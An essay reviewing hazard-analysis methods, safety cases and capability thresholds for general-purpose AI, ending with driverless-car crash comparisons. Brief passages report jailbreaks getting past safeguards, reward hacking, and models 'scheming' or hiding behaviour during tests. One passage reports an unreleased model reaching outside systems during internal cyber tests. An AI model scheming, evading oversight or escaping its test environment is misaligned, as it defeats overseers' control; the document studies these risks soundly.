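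The FMEA of the training data covered six filtering steps that the developers of Parti, an existing model, had published. At each step, the analysts asked how the filter could fail, for example by removing too little or too much. They found 22 failure modes, 12 of them with clear social or ethical implications. In one, a filter meant to remove non-English text also removes new English words and words that only certain social groups use. A model trained on the remaining data might be less useful to artists from those groups. The analysts knew of no earlier discussion of this problem.

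The STPA of the same stage identified 22 unsafe control actions, which are commands or missing commands that can lead to a hazard. Some involved people. For instance, the ethics staff could send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the filters. Finding such problems was the main benefit of using a second technique, because an FMEA of the filters alone does not examine how the two teams work together.

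For the product stage, the analysts found 14 failure modes with FMEA and 16 unsafe control actions with STPA. These counts do not show which technique is better, because the lists were incomplete by design, the same person led all the analyses, and a failure mode is a different kind of entry from an unsafe control action.

FMEA also ranks failures by a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

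Each factor runs from 1 to 10. For illustration, suppose the hospital's omission scores 10 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection, because a pharmacist may notice it. The product of these scores is 120. Suppose the lender's omission scores 5 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, because the applicant never sees the summary. Its product is 135, so the lost mortgage ranks above the possible death. But OpenAI's table ranks the hospital's omission first when the two are equally likely.

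The authors call their work a proof of concept. They had to assume how a company would arrange its teams and filters, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. But the study shows that analysts can find plausible hazards around a model without knowing how it works inside. It provides less evidence about how to analyze a model with many uses, because the authors chose a single use before they began. An analysis of how artists use a model would not cover a political campaign that used the same model to fake photographs of an opponent.

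### A guideline for newcomers

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) presented Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), a guideline for people with no training in system safety. To develop it, they applied STPA to three systems: a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each system.

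STPA's steps needed only a few adaptations, but the losses depended heavily on the setting. The sepsis and insulin systems could each cause a death. The six losses for storyboards included lost creativity, accessibility and reputation, and none was an injury. Only the storyboard case involved a general-purpose model, so the study offers little evidence about using such a model where a failure could kill someone.

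Drawing a boundary around a model was also difficult. Developers control a model's architecture and training data, but they do not control, and sometimes do not understand, what it learns from them. The paper therefore draws its boundaries around activities such as collecting data, developing a model and using the finished system.

Drawing the boundary around use also helps with the summarising model. In the hospital, the doctor prescribes from the summary, and the unsafe control action is an order for penicillin for an allergic patient. The prescribing software could take allergies directly from the patient's record, so that the order triggers a warning even if the summary is wrong. At the bank, the unsafe control action is a refusal, and the applicant cannot correct the summary before the decision. The bank could show it to the applicant first. These remedies don't require changing the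 model, but neither would work in the other setting.

Four graduate students tested a draft of PHASE, and their comments improved its wording, but the trial was too small to show whether the guideline helps newcomers find more hazards. PHASE's authors acknowledge that the analysts' values affect the results, and that a diagram of commands and feedback misses much of how people work together. Simon Mylius's 2025 study of frontier AI reports that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

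### Khlaaf's operating domains for AI

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) criticizes the framework that she and her colleagues built at OpenAI. She writes that it was unclear how to use the framework across many applications, and that headings such as "application" were too general to guide a systematic search for hazards.

She also objects to techniques borrowed from hardware, including FMEA and fault trees. Engineers developed these for parts that fail randomly, at measurable rates, whereas an AI model's failures are systematic. More rigorous development, the usual remedy for systematic failures in software, helps less with a model because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) extends Leveson and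 Thomas's case for STPA to AI, which can also cause harm when every part works as intended.

The objection is convincing against multiplying failure rates for an AI model as if it were a valve. It is less convincing against using FMEA to prompt questions, since the text-to-image analysts found the problem with the language filter without any failure rates. Khlaaf's own method has a similar gap, because she keeps the likelihood letters and rates one sample hazard 2B but leaves how to determine likelihood outside the scope of her paper.

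Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from "value alignment", the aim of making AI systems pursue human goals and values, because a system that does what its designers intended can still cause harm. For example, a self-driving car should move into the correct lane before a turn, but it also needs a safety requirement not to force other drivers to brake or swerve sharply. Likewise, a hospital that asks for summaries of under 100 words would need a separate requirement to include every allergy.

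Her main proposal is an operational design domain for AI systems in general. A self-driving car's domain is described by features such as road layouts and weather, which are of little use for a language model, so she defines five new categories. The table applies them to the summarising model. The entries in the last two columns are illustrative.

| Category | What it includes | Clinical note | Loan file |
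|---|---|---|---|
| Application area | 17 fields, from arts and culture to defence | Human health | Finance and economics |
| Users and agents | Users, people the output is about, data owners, labellers, human reviewers | Doctor and patient | Loan officer and applicant |
| Vector | Where a hazard enters or spreads, such as data, the model or an interface | Summary shown in the patient's record | Summary shown in the bank's decision software |
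| Protected characteristics | Age, race, disability, language, migration status and others | Disability, if the model omits more from long records | Migration status, if it omits foreign credit histories |
| Assets | Data, computing equipment, staff, money and others | Patient data | The bank's money |

Assessors go through every category, including those that do not look risky, and consider combinations, which can reveal hazards that no single category would. For instance, combining "finance" and "migration status" might lead assessors to test whether the model drops foreign credit histories more often than domestic ones. They rate each hazard, choose measures to reduce it and rate it again, until no undesirable risk remains.

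Khlaaf requires a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model that many fields will use. She compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. She thinks insisting on first evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task would be unproductive.

This rule gives analysts the function, setting and known users that the older techniques assume. But Khlaaf did not test it on a general-purpose model. Her three sample hazards involve a skin cancer classifier that works badly on darker skin, a self-driving car that accelerates after a calculation error, and a worker distressed by the hateful material they have to label. The classifier and the car each already have one defined task.

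### Eight hundred and fifty settings

If one assessment takes three weeks, a team could assess each of Khlaaf's 17 application areas once in about a year. But "human health" alone includes summarising notes for a surgeon, answering patients' questions and drafting appointment letters. Suppose, for illustration, that each area has 10 tasks and that 5 groups of users perform each task:

17 × 10 × 5 = 850 settings

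850 × 3 weeks = 2,550 weeks, or about 49 years

Forty-nine teams could finish in a year, but the developer might release a new model before then, and the teams would have to review much of the work.

Only the 17 areas come from Khlaaf. The figures for tasks and time are guesses, and different guesses would change the total. Each analysis in the text-to-image study took far less time, 10 to 12 hours. At 11 hours per setting, one person would need 9,350 hours, or more than five working years, to analyze all 850 settings. That would produce a single rough analysis of each setting, using one technique at one stage.

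Every use of a model relies on the same training data, so a team could analyse the data filters once and share the results. The importance of a gap in the data depends on the use, however, which limits how much work this avoids. If the filters removed many documents with drug names, a hospital would need to know, but a lender could probably ignore it.

### Ways to reduce the number

Ranking settings by severity and assessing only the top tenth would reduce the work, but it could miss less severe harms that affect many people. A team could assess those 85 settings in just under five years. The list would probably include the hospital but not the lender. If the lender handles 100,000 applications a year and the model makes a serious omission in 1 of every 1,000, the omissions would affect 100 applicants a year, none of them badly enough to move the lender up the ranking.

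Severity is also hard to judge before doing the analysis. An office tool for summarising emails could cause serious harm if a clinic's receptionist used it on a letter about a patient's allergies. A ranking based on the intended use would miss this, although a team that looked for foreseeable misuse might find it.

Analysts could instead group similar uses. One assessment might cover every setting in which a model summarises a file for a professional who then makes a decision. With ten settings in each group, the total would again be 85. The team would identify omission as a failure and could test how often it happens. But the group would include both the hospital and the lender, and neither could learn from a general test which lines must never be missing.

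Grouping settings by application area would keep the clinical knowledge together, but the same assessment would cover a surgeon's notes and a letter about hospital parking. Ideally, the settings in each group would have the same worst outcomes and safeguards, but analysts often discover those only by examining the settings one at a time.

A developer could also permit only the uses that someone has assessed, which would follow Khlaaf's rule closely. Assessing twenty settings would take one team 60 weeks. Customers would lose much of the versatility they were paying for, and the limits would be hard to enforce. A self-driving car approved only for daylight can measure the light, but a summarising tool approved only for loan files would have to recognise a clinical note from its text and refuse it.

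### Hazard analysis with a language model's help

Each of those methods reduces the number of assessments, but Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, try to reduce the work in each one. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with an STPA of an assistant that recommends hiking trails. The assistant, modelled on an existing product, runs inside ChatGPT and looks up trails in an outside database. The researchers chose it because developers would not normally do a hazard analysis for such an ordinary application.

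With the model's help, they listed 20 groups of people and organisations with an interest in the assistant and 145 losses those groups could suffer. They then identified 1,159 hazards that could lead to those losses. This took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model also helped to merge similar hazards into a list of 50, with a person deciding how finely to divide them. One was that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions, which they say they would not have thought of without such a systematic analysis.

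They then asked the model for ways to control the hazards and got 10 to 15 ideas for each. They worked through three hazards: poor personalisation, no central dashboard for monitoring the system, and no way for users to withdraw consent to the use of their data. They checked their own design against STPA's list of unsafe control actions and found that nothing in the design ensured that anyone would look at the new dashboard. They also found that data scientists might switch to a newer language model without checking how it works with the trail database, a hazard for almost any product built on a general-purpose model.

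This is a position paper with a single example, which leaves the quality of the list uncertain. The paper does not compare the list with one that experienced safety engineers wrote without the model, so a reader cannot tell what it missed. Some of the 50 entries are not hazards in the usual sense. A missing dashboard, for example, is a possible safeguard that the developers have not built. Dangerous trail conditions can hurt a hiker, but they were not among the three hazards the paper works through. The assistant and the analysis may also share a common cause of failure, because both relied on OpenAI's models. If those models contain little information about avalanches, the assistant may recommend an unsafe route and the analysis may omit the hazard.

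At $2 each, lists of hazards for all 850 settings would cost only $1,700. But even if each list were narrowed to 50 hazards, people would still have 42,500 to judge. At five minutes per hazard, that would take one person about 3,500 hours, or two working years, not including the time to design safeguards. The reviewers would also need to know the settings, since a hospital pharmacist and a loan officer would pick out different hazards from the same list.

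## Can a model be called safe apart from its use? 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, developers of general-purpose AI models have tested each model for a short list of dangerous abilities and promised stronger safeguards if it has them, rather than trying to analyse hundreds of settings. This means a model needs just one set of tests, whoever uses it later. Many safety engineers doubt that such tests can show a model to be safe, because the same model may be harmless in a bank and dangerous in a hospital.

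### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or hold a model back. In 2023, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of policies built on such thresholds, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen developers promised policies after government summits in Britain and South Korea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve policies that existed when it was published.

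The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2024, set thresholds in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, faster AI research, and a model's ability to acquire resources and run extra copies of itself. A model would reach one threshold if it could significantly help a non-expert cause severe harm with a known biological agent. More dangerous abilities required stronger safeguards. The lowest tier called for training the model to behave safely and filtering its inputs and outputs. A higher tier required a safety case showing that incidents would stay below a set number. The highest tier required preventing anyone from accessing the ability at all, which DeepMind described as an open research problem.

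OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2023 covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. In April 2025 OpenAI cut the list to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's rules. The new document covers models released to outside users and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the danger is that a model evades human oversight. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

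The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. Developers who sign it have to assess each of these models for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. They define risk tiers by what a model can do, decide in advance which tiers they will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies releasing the model. They also have to consider how people will get access to the model and what tools it can use, so the chapter takes some account of the setting in which a model is used.

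Developers have practical reasons for working this way. They must decide whether to keep training a model, and whether to release it, before most customers have thought of a use for it. Models also change faster than aircraft or medical devices, and customers can adapt them after release. Some abilities, such as a model's ability to hide its behaviour during tests, are alarming in any sector.

| | Hazard analysis of a product | Capability threshold for a model |
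|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A use, such as summarising clinical notes | An ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon |
| Main evidence | Causes of each hazard, traced through the design | Test scores, and experts' attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Usual response | Change the design, or add a backup or guard | Train the model to refuse, filter requests, protect the model from theft |
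| Reason to repeat the work | The product or its role changes | The model's abilities grow |

McDermid and colleagues point out that the abilities on developers' lists are not hazards in the engineering sense. A model that can run extra copies of itself might use them to cause great damage, look for signs of cancer, or draw pictures of cats. They compare such abilities to what aviation engineers call "particular risks", such as an engine burst that cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. One such event can lead to many different harms, which engineers cannot judge without knowing what surrounds the engine.

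Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare capability levels to safety integrity levels, since both require stricter safeguards as the danger rises. The comparison is limited because engineers derive an integrity level from a particular installation, whereas a developer assigns a capability level from the model's test results, usually without a target failure rate. Feakins and colleagues would like industry standards for capability levels, but they acknowledge long-standing doubts about integrity levels themselves.

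Test results also have to be judged in the context of how a model will be used. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, examining its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. The American institute found that the model would assist with potentially harmful requests when testers used "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreaks often succeed in tens of per cent of attempts, while a safety engineer may want no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations. Whether the jailbreak rate is acceptable depends on what a successful jailbreak would let someone do.

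### Dobbe's objection

The fullest statement of the engineers' objection comes from Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the International AI Safety Report that 96 experts had published a week earlier. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety belongs to a whole system, which includes the people who use the software, their instructions and their organisation.
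2. Reliability can belong to a single part, but reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system, and a safe system can contain unreliable parts.
3. Tests and safeguards for a model deal with its reliability.
4. Engineers can therefore set safety requirements only for a system in use, and then work out what those requirements demand of the model.
5. A general-purpose model has no single system of this kind, so nobody can call it safe by itself.

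Much of this argument comes from Leveson, whose work on software accidents supports its first steps. The experts' report defined a system as one or more models combined with components such as an interface or a filter, a definition that leaves out the user. It defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that people who accept these definitions will look for remedies in the software and overlook staff training, working procedures or a ban on a particular use.

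He uses facial recognition to show that reliability is not enough. A government that wants to persecute a minority can use an accurate system very effectively. Much of the harm in that example comes from the users' malice, but reliability is also not enough when nobody intends harm. A model could summarise a patient's file perfectly and still mislead the doctor because a clerk uploaded last year's file.

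Dobbe uses AI weather forecasting in aviation to illustrate the claim that reliability is not necessary for safety. A wrong forecast may cause serious problems, but crews can update it with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather, so the rest of the system keeps the model's error from causing an accident.

Dobbe also argues that the organisations that build and deploy a system should be responsible for preventing harm from malfunctions, because a user may have no realistic way to notice a fault. The experts' report described this harm as something that users do not intend. Dobbe replies that developers can foresee a malfunction once they know about it, even if a layperson cannot.

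The five steps are persuasive as an argument about what developers can claim. A high score on model tests does not establish that a hospital can use the model safely, and Khlaaf's rule of a separate assessment for each use fits the same reasoning. But a system containing a general-purpose model may still be safe, although Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron can suggest otherwise. If pilots can work safely with an unreliable forecast, as in his own weather example, a doctor may be able to work safely with an unreliable summary, provided that someone designs the rest of the system for it.

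Dobbe has a separate argument for avoiding these models in dangerous work. Nobody fully understands how a large model works inside, and the companies that train it are far from the doctors or engineers who understand the job. He regards this as the extreme case of Leveson's curse of flexibility, and recommends simpler models where a failure could cause serious harm. The advice is reasonable, but it rests on a prediction about complexity, and Dobbe does not compare accidents involving simple and general-purpose models in the same job. He also hedges on whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, answering "in some ways, yes."

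### Weapons and public access

Help with weapons is the hardest case for Dobbe's argument. A terrorist who wants to spread a disease could ask the same questions through a bank's chatbot or a homework tool, so the danger depends little on the customer's sector. Hospital managers would also struggle to assess this danger, while the developer can test for it once on behalf of everyone.

The setting still matters, but here it is society as a whole, including who can use the model and on what terms. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that a model cannot produce this kind of harm on its own. Someone also has to want to hurt people and have the materials to do it.

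*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) allows for a safety case in which a very large number of people use a model in open-ended ways. Its example is a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that anyone with a free online account can use. An AI assistant monitors for misuse and alerts a member of staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and supporting software, as well as some further training. If the model goes beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new case.

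The example also states what "safe enough" means. The chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million per year. A simple calculation shows how much access affects this target. Suppose that 100 million people use the model and that 1 in 10 million of them wants to commit mass murder. (All figures here except the target are illustrative.) If p is the chance per year that the model enables one such person to succeed, the yearly risk is approximately:

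100,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × p = 10p

To meet the target, p must be below 1 in 100 million. If the developer limits access to 1,000 scientists and the same share of them are dangerous, the risk is:

1,000 × 1/10,000,000 × p = p/10,000

For the scientists, p can be as high as 1 in 1,000. A model with p at one in a million would be well within that limit, but would exceed the limit for public use a hundredfold. The scientists' limit assumes that they are no better at making weapons than the general public, which is doubtful. Even so, the calculation shows that whether an ability is acceptable can depend on the form of access.

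No developer could measure a chance of 1 in 100 million directly. That would take about 300 million independent trials without a success, by the arithmetic used for the pedestrian detector, and nobody can ethically run even one trial of a real attack. Buhl and colleagues therefore sketch an "inability" argument. Experts choose abilities an attacker would need from the model, such as giving correct advice on a difficult laboratory step. Testers look for those abilities, and outside specialists try to draw them out. If the model lacks them, the developer argues that it cannot make the attack possible.

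The weakest part of that argument is the link between a test score and a number of deaths. Buhl and colleagues insist that a developer must justify this link and not just follow its own framework, because a safety case must explain why a model below the thresholds poses an acceptable risk. They do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient for a real model. McDermid and colleagues doubt that developers can make a strong inability argument without a much better understanding of what happens inside a model.

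More capable models will need other arguments. A 2024 proposal by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, which both Buhl's group and the York researchers use, lists three. A developer could argue that outside controls would stop the harm, that the model reliably behaves as intended, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged the model safe. McDermid and colleagues find the last argument "highly questionable". An adviser trained on the same data may share the model's blind spots, which would be another common-cause failure.

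Buhl and colleagues answer part of Dobbe's objection, since their safety case specifies a system, a setting and a limit on risk. But they confine it to catastrophes. Their case could be sound even if the model left a penicillin allergy out of a medical summary and the patient died, because one death is far below the limit of 1,000. A developer might be able to support the claim that a model is "safe enough for public access with respect to mass-casualty attacks", but calling the model "safe" without that qualification covers every other use as well.

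There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents in any industry. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, although they find that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Critics think they can give false confidence. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, a review warned that a safety case can become mere paperwork.

### Guards and contracts

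*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) raises a similar doubt about AI models but reaches a more practical conclusion. Very dependable systems need evidence from their design as well as from testing, and nobody understands a trained model well enough to provide the design evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that check its output. Engineers have long treated software of unknown provenance similarly.

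This works best when the AI has a specific function. If the hospital requires summaries to include every allergy, a short conventional program could compare each summary with the patient's record and hold back any that leaves one out. The model might still omit an allergy once in 1,000 summaries, but the doctor would see a warning instead of the faulty summary.

Some guards need AI themselves. A program that checks whether a self-driving car has missed a cyclist must be able to detect cyclists. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a different kind of system for the check. For example, if a car's vision system reports a bicycle on a motorway, a second program that applies the traffic rules might reject the report, because the bicycle could be a picture on the back of a lorry. They think the two systems would probably fail in different ways, but concede that neither experiment nor theory has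 confirmed this. The check could also be dangerous, because it might reject a correct report of a cyclist who had ridden onto the motorway by mistake.

Engineers have no specific list of hazards from which to design a guard for a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that such a model should arguably meet a higher standard than a product with one use, because it will face many more demands, yet it is harder to assure. In public debate, people often speak of "trust" instead. The security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes the trust we have in a friend who posts a letter for us from the trust we have in the postal service, which depends on rules, managers and laws. Because chatbots speak so well, people are drawn to trust them as they would a friend. Bloomfield and Rushby consider only the kind of trust we have in the postal service appropriate for a machine.

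They interpret trust in an institution as reliance on a contract, an explicit statement of what the system will do. For the hospital's summaries, the contract is the rule about allergies, but for a general-purpose model it has to be much vaguer. Their example is the list of principles that Anthropic used to train its Claude models, which includes choosing the less harmful of two answers. They would want a separate, well-tested guard to enforce such a contract, because training gives no assurance that the model will keep to it. A short program could help enforce the allergy rule by checking whether the word "penicillin" is missing, but no short program can check which of two answers is less harmful.

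Their approach therefore supports Dobbe's view of the model but contradicts his view of the system. A hospital does not need to know that a model is safe in general if it can check the few things that must be right. It is less clear how many tasks allow such a check. Comparing a summary with an allergy list is easy, but a subtle change in the meaning of a diagnosis is harder to detect.

### Deviation classes

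A hospital that designs its own checks still needs to know how the model tends to fail, and the developer is often the first to find out. McDermid and colleagues propose a way to pass that knowledge on to users. AI research has identified general ways that models go wrong. One is "distributional shift", when the inputs in use differ from those in training. Another is "reward hacking", when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. McDermid and colleagues call these "deviation classes", after the deviations that engineers look for in a HAZOP.

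A deviation class is too general to be a hazard, so analysts have to interpret it for each setting. For a self-driving car developed in France, they might ask whether the change to German roads could lead it to steer dangerously. To find out, they would check whether the two countries have different signs, and whether the signs they share are the same size, so that the car can read them from the same distance. Britain and the United States differ far more than France and Germany do, so a move between them could be more dangerous.

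The same approach would suit the summarising model. The entries in this table are illustrative.

| What the developer's tests find | HAZOP guideword | Hospital | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model drops rare details from long files | Omission | No mention of an allergy | No mention of the bank's own mistake |
| It adds plausible details that are not in the file | Commission | A drug the patient never took | A missed payment that never happened |
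| It confuses similar names | Other than | Another drug with a similar name | Another applicant's debts |

The developer would need to test for each weakness only once. Each customer would then work out the consequences, which requires knowledge the developer does not have. Customers would still have to assess hundreds of settings, but every assessment could start from known weaknesses.

McDermid and colleagues call the proposal speculative and have not tried the method on a real product. They admit that defining what a general-purpose model is deviating from would take more conceptual and experimental work. They also doubt that people could do the analysis by hand as fast as models change, so they suggest software that inserts artificial errors into a model's output and records what happens. Some dangers do not fit the method. If thieves copy a model, for example, its output has not deviated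 from anything, so McDermid and colleagues would treat the theft as a particular risk.

### The BIG argument

The York researchers' broader plan is to combine both sorts of evidence in one modular safety case. McDermid and colleagues sketched it in 2024, and Habli and colleagues developed it into the BIG argument, which stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It has four modules:

- an ethical argument that the benefits and remaining risks are fairly shared among the people affected;
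- a system argument about the hazards of the whole product in its setting;
- a model argument for AI trained to do one job, which follows the six stages of AMLAS;
- a model argument for general-purpose AI, based on its capabilities and safeguards.

The ethical argument comes first because a safety measure may have other drawbacks. One example is a robot that helps a disabled person dress at home. A support team can monitor the robot to make sure it is working, but the user may be undressed at the time. The safety case has to show how the designers balanced privacy against supervision and whether the people affected accept the result.

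Under the system argument, engineers identify hazards and divide the safety requirements among the parts. A good design can reduce the requirements on the model. In a drone, for instance, a simple monitor can block sudden large commands from an AI component that stabilizes the aircraft, so the engineers need less evidence that the AI never issues such commands.

Habli and colleagues use a system that recommends treatment for sepsis to show how a hazard in a hospital can guide changes to a model. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35 per cent of 2,160 test decisions, while doctors had made one in 3 per cent of the same cases. The researchers added a penalty for large changes to the model's training and gave it information about the previous dose. After retraining, the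 model recommended a large change in 8 per cent of cases. That is still more than twice the doctors' rate, and agreement with doctors does not prove that patients would do better. But the requirement to limit large changes came from a known danger to patients, and the researchers could measure whether the model had improved.

Habli and colleagues give no example for a general-purpose model comparable to the sepsis system, which was built for one job. Their main evidence in the general-purpose module is the government testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not about any hospital or vehicle. The diagram has an optional link from this module to the one for a specific job, but no worked case traces a finding about a general-purpose model through that link to its effect on a patient. They describe safety arguments for such models as early work that has not yet faced independent scrutiny, and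 they call urgently for case studies.

Their position on the dispute is still useful. They would stop labelling dangerous abilities "safe" or "unsafe". Instead, they would have developers establish with high confidence that a model does not hide its behaviour or undermine supervision, and have engineers assess safety as soon as they know where the model will be used. Developers would still test capabilities but could no longer call a model safe based on the results.

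### Safety cases over a model's whole life

Habli also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Feakins and Morgan. They criticise the safety cases that researchers have proposed for the most capable models. Most of these safety cases focus on the decision to release a model. According to Feakins and colleagues, the developer in effect argues that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers test whether an engine survives a collision with a bird, but they also rely on years of design decisions that made a failure less likely.

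They want developers to record the equivalent decisions for a model. To limit its knowledge of weapons, a developer might first remove dangerous material from the training data. Some would remain, because the data are too extensive to check completely, so the developer would train the model to refuse certain requests and add further safeguards. Finally, someone responsible for the risk would have to accept what was left. For example, OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research reported that a training method cut "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A safety case should explain why the remaining scheming is acceptable.

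Feakins and colleagues also find the definition of a hazard inconsistent. Some proposals consider only disasters with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Under such a definition, giving a model the wrong goal might count as a hazard only when the expected damage reaches a billion dollars. In ordinary safety engineering, the mistake would count as a hazard from the start, and its severity would determine how much work it deserved.

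The criticism of the earlier papers' emphasis is fair, though Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl's group and others do mention earlier stages of development. The alternative Feakins and colleagues propose is a basic diagram, drawn from published research, that covers weapons and deceptive models. No developer has tried it. Better training records would strengthen the evidence about a model, but a hospital could not learn from them what happens when a doctor relies on the model's summary.

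Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier can also update a model without the customer's knowledge. If a hospital tests its summarising tool in January and the supplier replaces the model in March, the safety case will still describe the January model. Lee and colleagues, who work at Australia's national science agency and the University of Ottawa, therefore propose safety cases that change with new test results. At a minimum, the supplier would have to tell the hospital about the update.

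A model can also cause trouble before anyone outside the company uses it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced tighter controls after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI isolated its test systems more strictly and further restricted their network access and its models' permissions. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards.

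The older methods suit this case rather well. A company's own test system has a known purpose, known users and an owner, and analysts can draw a boundary around it and list its network connections. The model's abilities determine how much damage an escape could do, but OpenAI mostly tightened controls on the setting.

OpenAI nevertheless wants the law to focus on abilities. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer argues for mandatory national safety requirements that are "capability-based" (Lehane, 2026). Such requirements could oblige every large developer to test whether its models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, which individual customers cannot do well. A hospital would still have to check for itself whether the model leaves out allergies.

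## Vehicles, robots and medical devices: approval before use

Regulators in transport and medicine deal with products with a stated purpose. A company that builds a general-purpose model into such a product has to say what the product does and where people will use it, which gives safety engineers most of what they need for a hazard analysis. A company that sells the same model without a stated purpose may never need approval.

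### Large models in driving systems

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its driving software in December 2025. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data and reacts quickly. Another, a vision-language model trained with Google's general-purpose Gemini, helps interpret rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Waymo trains very large models in data centres and uses them to train smaller ones that fit in the car.

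Passengers cannot use Gemini's other abilities, such as writing a poem or explaining a tax form. The driving software produces a path for the car, and a separate layer checks it. The company decides which streets the car may use and in what weather. If the car cannot continue, it has to stop somewhere safe. Engineers can therefore apply ISO 21448 and UL 4600 much as they would to a car with older software, although a larger model may fail in less familiar ways.

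### How often driverless cars crash

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has made the main independent comparison of automated vehicles with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Eric Teoh and colleagues, uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Operators of automated vehicles must report even slight bumps, which human drivers seldom report. The researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes and kept the 22 per cent that police would probably have recorded. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* breaks down the remaining crashes by company. Waymo had 89, including 64 with no driver in charge.

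Waymo also publishes its own comparison. Waymo counts crashes with a reported injury, over a longer period and more than five times the distance.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes counted | Those police would probably record | Those with a reported injury |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 |
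| Human crashes per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The two human rates are almost equal, although one covers all police-reported crashes and the other only crashes with injuries. Two of Waymo's adjustments probably explain much of this. It adds an estimate for injury crashes that are never reported to the police, and it weights each city's human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they show how much the results depend on the human benchmark. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

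Some of that reduction arises because driverless cars often have nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones. When Jang left out the empty cars, the driverless share rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap in severity. The sample included only 80 occupied cars, and cars with passengers may also drive at different times and on different routes.

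Driverless cars also differ from human drivers in the types of crash they have. Jang compared the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data, and found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share for driverless cars. In rear-end collisions, the driverless car was usually the one in front. Jang used a language model to sort the crash reports, and its categories matched the federal coding only 74 per cent of the time, but the single-vehicle result remained after Jang corrected for the model's errors. Waymo's figures show a similar pattern. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the human benchmark, while rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below.

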